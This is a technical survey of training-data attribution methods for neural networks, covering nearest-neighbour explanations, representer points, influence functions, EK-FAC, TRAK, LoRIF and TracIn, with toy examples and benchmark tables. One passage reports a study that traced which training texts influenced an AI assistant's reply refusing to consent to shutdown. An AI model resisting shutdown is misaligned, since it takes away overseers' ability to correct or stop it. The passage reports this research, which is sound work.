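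The choice of layer involves a compromise. Comparing examples at the last hidden layer separates the classes well, but finds the right subclass no more often than comparing raw inputs. Using all the layers recovers some of the detail about subclasses. But on two of the datasets, the all-layer rankings from trained and untrained networks had a correlation above 0.7, which means that much of the measured similarity between examples had little to do with training.

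*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström et al., 2025) examines individual layers of the image classifier ResNet-18. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers returned pictures with similar colours and textures. The middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights, and the deepest layers returned vehicles that sometimes looked quite different. Which examples count as similar to the network therefore depends on the layer, and no single layer gives the correct answer.

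*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) supports part of Hanawa and colleagues' ranking: it reports that similarity between hidden states finds training examples of the query's class more reliably than influence functions do. Hanawa and colleagues took the low scores of influence functions as a reason not to use them for similarity-based explanations, and that still seems right. But a low score on the class test does not show that an influence estimate is wrong, since Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments with filtered corpora suggest that the examples that taught a model something need not share the property in question.

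### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

In the methods described so far, the network computes its answer from its weights, without looking up any training examples. Showing five similar dogs as neighbours next to the answer "dog" therefore doesn't establish that those examples produced it.

An alternative is to discard the network's last step and predict from the neighbours' labels instead. The neighbours then explain the prediction because they determined it, but this is a new predictor. If it labels the dark cat "cat", the neighbours explain that correct answer but not the original network's mistake.

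Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, take the vote across every layer. For each layer they find the 75 nearest training examples using locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar lists so that the search can skip most of the data. For each possible label, they count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. They compare that count with the counts for several hundred labelled examples held out from training.

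Suppose a network has four such layers, and 270 of the 300 neighbours are dogs, so the label "dog" has 30 disagreements. If 600 of 750 held-out examples have at least 30 disagreements with their own correct labels, "dog" gets a score of 600/750 = 0.8. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and Papernot and McDaniel call that score the prediction's credibility. On images unlike anything in the training data, average credibility fell below 10 per cent, while the ordinary network's confidence was still 20 to 50 per cent. A user can therefore learn from a low score that the training data contains no good precedent for a query.

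In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) use a simpler method for language models. They average the activations just before the output layer over the words of the text, then use the result as input to a wrapper, which is a classic method such as nearest neighbours or a decision tree. They state that the resulting explanations are faithful to the wrapper and not to the original network. Dong and colleagues' method, EBE-DNN, uses cosine similarity to find the nearest neighbours in a single layer of an image classifier, then takes a majority vote among them.

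The vote lowers accuracy only slightly, as these percentages show. The wrapper box figures are for nearest neighbours on DeBERTa-large, a language model often used for classification.

| Method | Task | Original network | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Handwritten digits | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | House numbers | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Traffic signs | 93.4 | 93.6 |
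| Wrapper box | Toxic statements | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| Wrapper box | Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.8 | 91.0 |

EBE-DNN's accuracy depends heavily on the layer used and only slightly on the number of neighbours. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the middle layers were the most accurate, and often more accurate than the network. On CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 roughly matched the network, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. It therefore makes sense to try several layers on held-out data. Dong and colleagues compared the layers on the test images, so their best layer's accuracy is probably slightly overstated.

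The wrapper and the original network can also give different answers even when their accuracy is similar. In the toxicity task, the wrapper was slightly more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms, but it caught only 68 per cent of the toxic statements, compared with 74 per cent for the original network. Someone who wants to explain the deployed network's answer to a query should at least check that the vote agrees with it.

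When nearest neighbours vote on a prediction, some questions about removing training data are easy to answer. Su and colleagues looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change a given prediction, and with nearest neighbours they found one for every test input. For toxic statements, the median set had 211 examples. The result is exact for the nearest-neighbour wrapper, because removing examples only requires repeating the vote without them. But the stored activations stay fixed, even though the network that produced them also learned from the removed examples. Retraining the network without those examples could change every stored activation.

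A user can see the entire basis for a prediction made from ten neighbours in one layer, but any readable explanation must leave out most of the votes when the method uses 75 neighbours in each of several layers.

### Writing the output as a sum over training examples

Nearest neighbours either vote or don't. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, instead give every training example a share of the output. Their method relies on the last layer of most classifiers being simple: it multiplies the activations below it by a table of weights to get a score for each class. They write that score as

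score for the query = sum of αᵢ (fᵢ · f) over all training examples i

Here f is the query's activations just before the last layer, fᵢ is the same for training example i, and fᵢ · f is their dot product. The weight αᵢ is

αᵢ = −(1 / 2λn) × (change in example i's loss per unit increase in its class score)

where n is the number of training examples. The remaining symbol, λ, is the strength of L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. Training minimizes the average loss plus λ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights.

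The formula depends on this penalty. Once training has settled, the penalty's pull towards zero exactly balances the combined pull of the examples, so the last-layer weights equal a sum with one term per example. Multiplying that sum by f gives the formula. Without the penalty, the examples' pulls cancel out, and this balance gives no expression for the weights.

An example contributes a lot if it resembles the query and the network fits it poorly. Yeh and colleagues call an example excitatory if its contribution is positive and inhibitory if it is negative.

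The one-number model can be treated as a last layer whose single activation is always 1. The penalty changes its output from 5 to 5/(1 + 2λ), and a training value z contributes (z − output)/(6λ) to that output.

| λ | Output | Contribution of 2 | Contribution of 4 | Contribution of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.81 | −23.40 | −6.73 | 34.94 |
| 0.125 | 4 | −2.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 2.17 |

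Each row adds up to its output, apart from rounding. But the value 4 is inhibitory in the top row, irrelevant in the middle and excitatory at the bottom, even though the three rows share the same training data and differ only in the penalty.

Most finished networks do not meet the formula's conditions exactly. Yeh and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer with the penalty, using the original network's outputs instead of the true labels as targets. On CIFAR-10, the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones. Retraining took about seven seconds, and each query took a tenth of a second, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

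Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, report two faults with retraining. The retrained network is not the original, and the explanation depends on the penalty strength, λ, that the user picks. For one CIFAR-10 image, changing λ changed which training pictures ranked highest. Matching the original network's outputs is evidently not enough to determine the explanation, because two last layers can give nearly the same outputs but different weights to the training examples.

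The other fault is that the ranking barely changes between queries that the network puts in the same class. The method returned the same three training images, in the same order, for four test images in one class. This happens because a few poorly fitted examples have such large αᵢ that similarity to the query hardly affects the ranking. In the one-number model, where all inputs have the same activation, the ranking could not change at all.

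This casts some doubt on Yeh and colleagues' best example. Their network misclassified 12 test images of antelopes as deer, and the same four training pictures were among the most inhibitory for all 12. The pictures contained antelopes but had labels such as "elephant" or "zebra". Those labels are plainly wrong, but the pictures' recurrence is weak evidence that they caused each mistake, because the method tends to return the same training pictures for queries with the same predicted class.

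Sui and colleagues' own version avoids the penalty. It uses the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) to approximate the loss near the original weights, and its rankings differ between queries. Its formula is similar to that of an influence function. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) also replaces the last layer, but fits the replacement as a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on training examples near the boundary between classes. Most examples then contribute exactly zero, so the list is short, but it still explains the replacement layer rather than the original one.

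### HD-Explain

*Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) presents HD-Explain, which leaves the original network unchanged. It needs a trained classifier whose gradients can be computed and the labelled training data, but no records from training.

For each example, the method computes a list s. The list contains the class probabilities, in logarithmic form, and the gradient of the class's log-probability with respect to the input, which shows how changing each pixel would change the prediction. For a training example the class is its label, and for the query it is the network's prediction. The score for a query a and a training example b is

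score(a, b) = k (s_a · s_b) + s_b · ∇_a k + s_a · ∇_b k + trace(∇_a ∇_b k)

where k is an ordinary measure of how close the two inputs and their labels are, and ∇_a k is its gradient with respect to a. The leading term is large when the inputs are close and the network responds to them in the same way. With the default choice of k, the final term depends only on the data and not on the network. Sarvmaili and colleagues conjecture that the two middle terms reflect how the prediction would change if a training example lay closer to the query.

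The score's formula comes from a statistical measure of how far a set of data departs from a model's distribution. The measure averages this score over pairs of examples, and training should make that average small. Reading each pair's score as "support" for a prediction is an interpretation, and the theory does not imply that removing a high-scoring example would change the prediction.

The storage needed grows with the size of the input, not the size of the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and ten possible classes, so storing a four-byte number for each takes about 616 megabytes for 50,000 images. Storing 512 activations per image would take about a sixth of that, while storing a full gradient per image for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights would take about 2.2 terabytes.

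To test HD-Explain, Sarvmaili and colleagues added slight noise to training images, used the noisy images as queries, and checked whether the original image ranked first. HD-Explain ranked it first more than 80 per cent of the time. Influence functions, representer points and a simplified checkpoint method, all limited to the last layer, did so at most 10 per cent of the time.

This is a test of retrieval, and comparing pixels directly would probably pass it too, because slight noise barely changes them. When the researchers flipped the images horizontally instead, HD-Explain did worse, though the drop was smaller for a variant that works on the last hidden layer. They also found that HD-Explain's top matches share the query's colours, background and object position. So if HD-Explain returns dark pictures for the dark cat, the user can't tell whether the network relies on darkness or the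 pixels are just similar.

### Why a near neighbour may have had no effect

None of these searches measures how an example affected the network during training. A new photograph added to the store after training will rank first if its activations are close enough to the query's, even though it cannot have influenced the network.

The same can happen with a genuine training example. Suppose the fully fitted one-number model had a fourth training value, 5. The mean of 2, 4, 5 and 9 is still 5, so a search for values near the output would return the 5 first, at a distance of zero. But removing it and training again would leave the model unchanged. Removing 2 or 9, the values farthest from the output, would change the output most.

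It is harder to say how often similarity and influence diverge in large models. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 scoring methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods of the same kind, such as two based on gradients, produced moderately similar rankings of the training data. Methods of different kinds, such as hidden-state similarity and gradients, produced rankings with little in common, and the amount of overlap depended more on the task than on the model. The comparison doesn't show which kind is right, because the researchers did not retrain the models without the top-ranked documents.

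Similarity can still be useful for choosing data despite low agreement. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, models fine-tuned on examples chosen by hidden-state similarity did better on two tasks than those fine-tuned on examples chosen by influence functions, and roughly as well on a third. Schoenegger and Roth suggest one reason is that two methods can rank a whole dataset differently and still often agree on which of two documents matters more.

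Descriptions of current systems sometimes fail to distinguish similarity from influence. In the abstract of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write that Steerling-8B, a language model built to be easier to interpret, "attributes the output to" training data. They also describe this step there as a way to "retrieve similar training data", but similarity alone would not show that the retrieved passages caused the output.

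Similarity can predict influence better when the measure of similarity is trained for that purpose. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) presents AirRep, which tunes a separate encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, for the particular model and task so that closeness reflects influence. AirRep outperformed a leading gradient method that needed 48 times as much storage. Its search takes as little computation as any other nearest-neighbour search, but the encoder has to be trained first and tuned again for each new model.

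## Estimating a training example's influence from the finished model

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how the query's loss would change if a training example had been left out. It needs the finished weights and the training data, but no records from training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traces the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s, and its use on neural networks to a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang.

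### Deriving the formula

The derivation fades one example out of the training data and follows the effect on the query.

1. Training minimizes the sum of the losses on all examples. Subtract ε times the loss on example i. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = 1 the example is gone.
2. At the original minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Without example i's gradient, gᵢ, they add up to −gᵢ, so the weights have to move until the sum is zero again.
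3. The Hessian H of the summed loss gives the change in the total gradient for a small move of the weights. The move that restores the balance is therefore about H⁻¹gᵢ, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
4. The query's own gradient, g_q, converts that move into a change in the query's loss.

The result is

change in query loss without example i ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ gᵢ

In the fully fitted one-number model, θ = 5 and the query's true value is 10, so the query gradient is −5. Each of the three training losses has a second derivative of 1, so H = 3 and multiplying by H⁻¹ divides by 3.

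| Value removed | Its gradient | Estimated move of θ | True move of θ | Estimated change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −4 | −1.33 | −2 | +6.67 | +12 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.5 | −1.67 | −2.375 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | +1.5 | −5 | −6.375 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but all are too small in magnitude because H still includes the removed example. Only two values remain after a removal, so the curvature should be 2. Dividing by 2 instead of 3 gives the true change in θ in every row, and the estimated changes in loss become +10, −2.5 and −7.5. The remaining error comes from step 4, which treats the curved query loss as a straight line.

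Park and colleagues start from a logistic regression version of the formula that includes this correction. In a dataset of a million examples, a single one rarely accounts for much of the curvature, so omitting the correction usually does little harm. The correction can matter for an unusual example that is almost the only one constraining some of the weights.

### Unfinished training, flat directions and damping

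The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Real networks usually fail both conditions.

The three-step run stopped at θ = 1.422, before reaching a minimum. For this run, the formula estimates that removing the 9, the 4 or the 2 would raise the query loss by 21.7, 7.4 or 1.7, respectively. Skipping each value's step in the actual run raises it by 7.58, 2.99 or 1.40. The order is right again, but this time the estimates are too large, because the formula assumes the model reaches a new minimum after the removal, while the run took only one small step on each value.

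The inverse fails because a network with more weights than training examples usually has directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so inverting H would mean dividing by zero. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the original formula is undefined for such networks, and that in practice researchers make two changes to it.

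The first is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G. This treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of that output. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature. The second is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so (G + λI)⁻¹ always exists.

Damping makes the calculation numerically easier, but it also changes the estimates, because it in effect penalizes moving the weights away from their current values. With λ = 3, the one-number model's estimates would all halve. In a network, the same λ has little effect in directions with high curvature but dominates in nearly flat ones, so it can also change how the examples rank.

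### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, would have about 15 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Computing H⁻¹g_q once for each query, then taking its dot product with every training example's gradient, reduces the work without losing accuracy. This still requires the inverse Hessian and a gradient for every training example. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle these two requirements.

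**Gradient similarity** drops the Hessian and scores an example by g_q · gᵢ, the product in the earlier table for θ = 0 and θ = 5. It needs one gradient per training example. If a user stores these, usually in compressed form, each new query requires only one more gradient and its dot product with each stored gradient.

In the one-number model, dropping the Hessian only multiplies every score by 3, but with more weights it can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (3, 0), and example B's is (0, 2). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, but the influence function divides by the curvature and gives A 0.3 and B 2. A has the larger gradient, but its score drops because the rest of the data strongly constrains the weight it acts on.

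**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature but treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the weight gradient is a product of two lists, the incoming activations and an error signal at the layer's outputs. If the two lists vary independently, two small tables describe the curvature, one for how the activations vary together and one for the error signals. A GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights. Its exact block of the Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two tables have 10 million. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along each main direction of the tables, which adds one number per weight and corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

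EK-FAC stores these tables but no training gradients, so the user has to compute the gradient of every candidate training example again for each new query. For a whole pretraining corpus, this would take as much compute as pretraining the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes two ways to reduce the compute: scoring only candidates that a text search has selected, and handling many queries in a single pass over the data.

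With these shortcuts, the researchers applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights, though only to one type of layer and a fraction of the corpus. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top-ranked passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were unrelated to its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a scientist tells a spaceship's computer, Hal, that the crew have to leave. The researchers did not retrain either model without these passages, so they did not directly test the passages' influence.

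**TRAK** multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which turns millions of values into a much shorter list while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix for these short lists is small enough to invert directly. Each training example's score also depends on how badly the model fits it, so examples the model predicts with confidence get small scores. TRAK stores one short list per training example. A new query requires computing one gradient, shortening it the same way and quickly comparing it with the stored lists.

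The full version of TRAK repeats all this for several independently trained models and averages the results. TRAK is meant to predict how retrained models behave, but the gradients of any one network partly reflect its own starting weights and data order, which a retrained model would not share. Averaging reduces the effect of these differences. On two tasks, Park and colleagues matched the accuracy of an approach that trains thousands of models, using 100 to 1,000 times less computation. However, someone who has only the final model cannot train the others, and so can use only the weaker single-model version.

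**TrackStar** is a similar method built for large language models. According to Quirke and colleagues, it rescales each gradient by the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps, corrects for curvature with a matrix built from the gradients, and compresses the result. Developers seldom release the optimizer's state, which includes those averages, but anyone with the weights and the data can estimate similar ones from fresh gradients. TrackStar stores the compressed gradients, so a new query again requires computing one gradient and searching the stored ones.

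Storing training gradients is worthwhile only if there are many queries. Quirke and colleagues' software also lets the user fix the queries in advance. It then computes each training gradient once, scores it against every query and discards it. This needs very little disk space and no compression, but any later query requires another full pass over the training data.

### LoRIF and the price of a gradient store

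Compressing gradients more reduces storage but makes the influence scores worse. LoGRA, a 2024 method that also stores compressed gradients, spends 96 per cent of its query time loading them. LoRIF, which Li and colleagues built on LoGRA, uses two approximations to reduce this loading.

For each layer, LoRIF first shrinks the gradient with random projections on both sides, as LoGRA does. In the GPT-2 layer above, shrinking each side by a factor of 4 leaves a table of 192 by 768, or 147,456 numbers. LoRIF then approximates this table by the product of one column and one row, which needs only 960 numbers. Using more columns and rows improves the approximation but requires more storage.

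The second approximation is to correct for curvature only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most. LoRIF's score is a gradient similarity minus a correction for each of these directions. In other directions, the curvature is small compared with the damping, so a correction would hardly matter.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small with 232,585 training passages from Wikipedia. Storage is in gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 gigabytes each), and the times are for a batch of 487 queries.

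| Method | Stored (GiB) | Time for the batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds | 0.01 |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 575 | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
| TrackStar | 575 | 241 seconds | 0.26 |
| LoGRA | 575 | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, large store | 511 | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, medium store | 17 | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, small store | 4 | 3 seconds | 0.14 |
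| EK-FAC | 2 | 20 hours | 0.39 |

Correcting for curvature raises the LDS from 0.06 to 0.31 at the same storage, so gradient similarity is a poor choice when the aim is to predict the results of retraining. EK-FAC is the most accurate method and by far the slowest. LoRIF with its large store is more accurate than LoGRA but no faster. LoRIF's advantage is in its smaller stores. The medium one nearly matches a 144 GiB LoGRA store, which scored 0.21 and took 56 seconds.

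The savings are greater for larger models. For the fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, LoGRA needed 1,639 GiB of storage and took 782 seconds to answer 1,000 queries, while LoRIF needed 81 GiB and took 36 seconds. Retraining such a model many times is not feasible, so Li and colleagues used a "tail-patch" test, in which they took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the model's answer became. With the 81 GiB store, LoRIF scored slightly lower than LoGRA (0.50 per cent against 0.55). It scored 0.99 per cent with a 647 GiB store, still using less storage and time than LoGRA. For Apertus-70B, which had 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF answered 1,000 queries in under four minutes with a 334 GiB store.

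These times exclude building the store, which requires computing one gradient per training example. Building it took about 70 hours for OLMo on one graphics processor and nearly eight days for Apertus on two. Both stores cover only the fine-tuning data, so they can't help explain what the models learned in pretraining.

Li and colleagues also tested the scores against leave-one-out retraining, which few others have done with a language model. They removed 50 random examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024, repeated the training with 50 random seeds, and averaged the effects. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA. Because they also averaged the scores over 50 trained models, the result supports using influence functions to estimate an example's average effect across training runs, but it is little evidence of how accurate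 scores from one finished model would be.

### Are influence functions fragile?

Earlier tests on single models were much less encouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the effects of removing examples one at a time. After each removal, they continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch, to save computation.

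For a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, influence estimates computed with the exact Hessian had a rank correlation with retraining of 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it did not. The correlation also fell as the network was made wider or deeper. For a network with 2,600 weights trained on handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for the test image with the highest loss and ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. For ResNet-50, a far larger image classifier, it was only 0.22.

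On ImageNet, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15 for two test images. But Basu and colleagues also found a problem with using the retraining results as the reference. When they trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one picture out of 1.2 million would probably have a much smaller effect, so the retraining results were largely noise, and even a perfect estimate would have matched them poorly.

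The main reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining from scratch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end in a different place from retraining that starts at the finished weights.
- Damping holds the weights near their current values, and ordinary retraining does not.
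- A model that has not converged keeps changing when training continues, whatever the removed example did.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Software solves for the inverse only approximately.

The three-step run shows how misleading the third part can be. If we continue training from θ = 1.422 until the model settles, the query loss falls from 36.79 to 12.5 with all three values. Without the 9, θ rises only to 3 and the loss falls only to 24.5. Removing the 9 therefore raises the final loss by 12, but comparing the loss before and after this further training makes the removal look helpful.

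In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. They regard these parts as differences in what is being estimated rather than as errors, and they call the quantity that the damped formula does estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF treats the finished model's current outputs as the correct answers for the training data, so the finished weights count as a minimum. It then removes the loss on one example and penalizes moving the weights far. The table gives the rank correlation of influence estimates with three references, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

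| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, and are not fragile. The right-hand column supports the claim of accuracy, with LeNet as a partial exception. The agreement also makes the PBRF useful to developers, who can check an approximation such as EK-FAC against it without retraining from scratch. But high agreement is unsurprising when the PBRF is so close to the influence function formula. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF is tailored to influence functions. It is also hard to think of anyone who would want to know the PBRF for its own sake.

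The left-hand column is the relevant one for learning what an example contributed to the model, and it shows no detectable agreement. With only 20 removed examples per network, a correlation would need to be about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could have missed a weak relationship. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.40 suggests that a relationship exists, at least after averaging over many runs. But they used a different kind of model and different training, so averaging may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

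In a second reply, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, however, Epifano and colleagues also saw the correlation fall sharply for larger networks. They attribute this to the retraining procedure, because the loss jumped during retraining, which suggests the weights had left the minimum where they started. These results weaken the claim that depth itself causes the failure, but they give no reason to trust the scores for a large network.

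Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions on theoretical grounds. They show that differentiating through the whole training run (the subject of the next section) leads to the influence function if training is long enough, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. On this account, the formula approximates how removing an example shifts the distribution of models that training can produce. That fits the finding that influence estimates agree poorly with single retrained models and better with averages over retrained models.

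Few researchers still defend the original formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, reports that the formula performs poorly in practice and presents Bae and colleagues' version instead.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) uses "fragile" in an older sense that none of these replies addresses, which is sensitivity to small changes in the query. The query's gradient depends on its input, so slightly altering the pixels of the cat photograph could reorder the training pictures. For a simple network, the effect grows with the number of pixels. A user can test for this with little computation by adding a small amount of noise to the query and checking whether the same examples still rank highest.

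### Further training as the reference

If influence scores from a finished model neither match the effect of retraining nor correspond to any question people naturally ask, it is unclear what to compare them with. Wei and colleagues argue that such scores can measure only the model's current sensitivity to a training example, not how much the example contributed to the model. They therefore argue that the scores should be compared with the effect of further training with and without that example, averaged over random seeds.

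This reference needs only the weights and the data, and the usual methods approximate it. If the extra training is short enough that the loss is approximately linear, the difference between the two runs is proportional to gradient similarity. Accounting for curvature gives the damped influence function. The derivation doesn't assume that the loss has a single minimum or that the model has converged. For a model that has not converged, it gives an additional term that existing methods omit.

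Wei and colleagues then measured how good the approximations are by taking the cosine similarity between each method's scores and the further-training scores. They tested small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for the images and the text, and averaged every result over 100 seeds.

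On the tabular data, gradient similarity's agreement scores were initially among the highest of any method, but they fell with further training. Influence functions with iterative solvers were steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but never reached gradient similarity's initial level. EK-FAC did better than the iterative solver on some datasets and worse on others. The single-model version of TRAK agreed poorly.

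The model with two weights shows why the first-order scores decay. After very brief further training, leaving out A and leaving out B affect the query in a ratio of 3 to 2, as gradient similarity predicts. If training continues until the weights settle, the ratio becomes 0.3 to 2, as the influence function predicts. This also explains why gradient similarity did so well here but so badly in Li and colleagues' comparison, which used complete retraining as the reference.

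The reference also has a weakness, because the right scores depend on how long the further training lasts. In the fully fitted one-number model, leaving out the 9 raises the query loss by 2.25 after one more epoch at the original learning rate, and by 12 once the model has converged without it. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right. Until that is resolved, a sensitivity score should be reported with the amount of further training it assumes.

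Agreement was much lower for every method on CIFAR-10 (photographs) and SST-2 (text). Wei and colleagues trace this to the further-training scores, which behave differently on these datasets than on tabular data, so the approximations may not be the only cause. But they concede that the methods may not resemble further training at all on these two datasets. This is a serious gap, because most people want explanations for photographs and text. The owner of the misread cat would have no good reason to believe that the network is most sensitive to the top-ranked picture.

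The owner could measure influence directly for a handful of pictures. Wei and colleagues found that direct measurements agreed better with the approximations when averaged over more random seeds, but most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20. With that many seeds, checking the five top-ranked pictures would take 60 to 120 short runs, because each seed needs one run on all the data and five that each leave out one picture.

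## Using checkpoints or replaying the training run

The final weights show how sensitive the trained network is to a training example. Finding out how the example affected the network during training requires checkpoints from the run or the ability to repeat the run exactly.

### Crediting each example with a fall in the loss

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, is a form of bookkeeping. Every training step changes the query's loss a little, and the method credits that change to the example used in the step:

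credit of example i = sum of (query loss before the step − query loss after it) over all steps that used i

The credits of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. In the three-step run, the loss falls by 13.21, from 50 to 36.79. The steps on 2, 4 and 9 account for 1.98, 3.65 and 7.58 of that fall.

Exact bookkeeping is rarely possible. Most training steps use a batch of examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among them. The developer would also have to know the query while training, to measure its loss at each step. TracIn deals with the first problem by approximating the change with gradients, which do divide among the members of a batch:

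TracIn score = sum of η (g_q · gᵢ) over all steps that used i

Here η is the learning rate, divided by the batch size if training uses batches, and both gradients are taken at the weights just before the step. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the formula's predicted change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

For the second problem, Garima and colleagues use whatever checkpoints the developer saved:

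checkpoint score = sum of η (g_q · gᵢ) over all saved checkpoints

Both gradients now come from the checkpoint. The formula treats each example as if training had used it exactly once since the previous checkpoint, at a constant learning rate. The table shows the results of all three formulas for the three-step run, with the final weights as the only checkpoint.

| Value | Exact credit | TracIn | Final checkpoint only | Rise in loss if the run skips the value |
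|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 2.21 | 2.99 |
| 9 | 7.58 | 7.93 | 6.50 | 7.58 |

The credits for 2 and 4 are positive, although removing either value helps the fully fitted model. During these three steps θ never exceeds 1.422, so every example raises it towards the query's value of 10. In a longer run, the value 2 starts to receive negative credit in the third epoch, once θ has passed 2, and its total becomes negative in the sixth. The total for 4 stays positive for more than 20 epochs because its early steps added so much positive credit.

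An example's credit also differs from the effect of skipping it in the same run. The step on 2 lowered the loss by 1.98, but skipping it raises the final loss by only 1.40. Without that step, θ is lower when training reaches the 4, so the step on 4 is larger and makes up part of the difference. TracIn does not account for such compensation by later steps. Only the last example's exact credit equals the effect of skipping it.

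If training continues at a constant learning rate, the one-number model settles into a cycle, with θ at 5.25 after each epoch. Each further epoch still adds 2.07 to the credit for the 9 and subtracts 1.60 from the credit for the 2 and 0.47 from the credit for the 4, even though the model ends the epoch where it began. This matters less in networks that come to fit every training example, because their gradients shrink towards zero.

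Garima and colleagues see an advantage for TracIn over leave-one-out retraining, which can miss the influence of a picture that has many near-copies. TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it, rather than measuring the effect of removing it. This helps explain how the cat's loss changed during training, but TracIn doesn't estimate how the network would have turned out without the copies.

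### What TracIn finds, and which checkpoints it needs

In the main test of TracIn, Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, trained a network and ranked the pictures by each one's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled picture should rank high, because the network can learn its label from little else in the data. More than 80 per cent of the mislabelled pictures were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but the test gives little evidence of whether TracIn finds the right examples for a user's query.

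The researchers showed the most helpful and most harmful training pictures for photographs from ImageNet. The most harmful pictures for a church understandably included castles. For a chameleon, they included a similar lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. The researchers had already removed training pictures that the network misclassified, because such pictures have large gradients and rank highly for many unrelated queries. Without this filtering, the top of a TracIn ranking is likely to contain the same outliers that appear in influence-function rankings.

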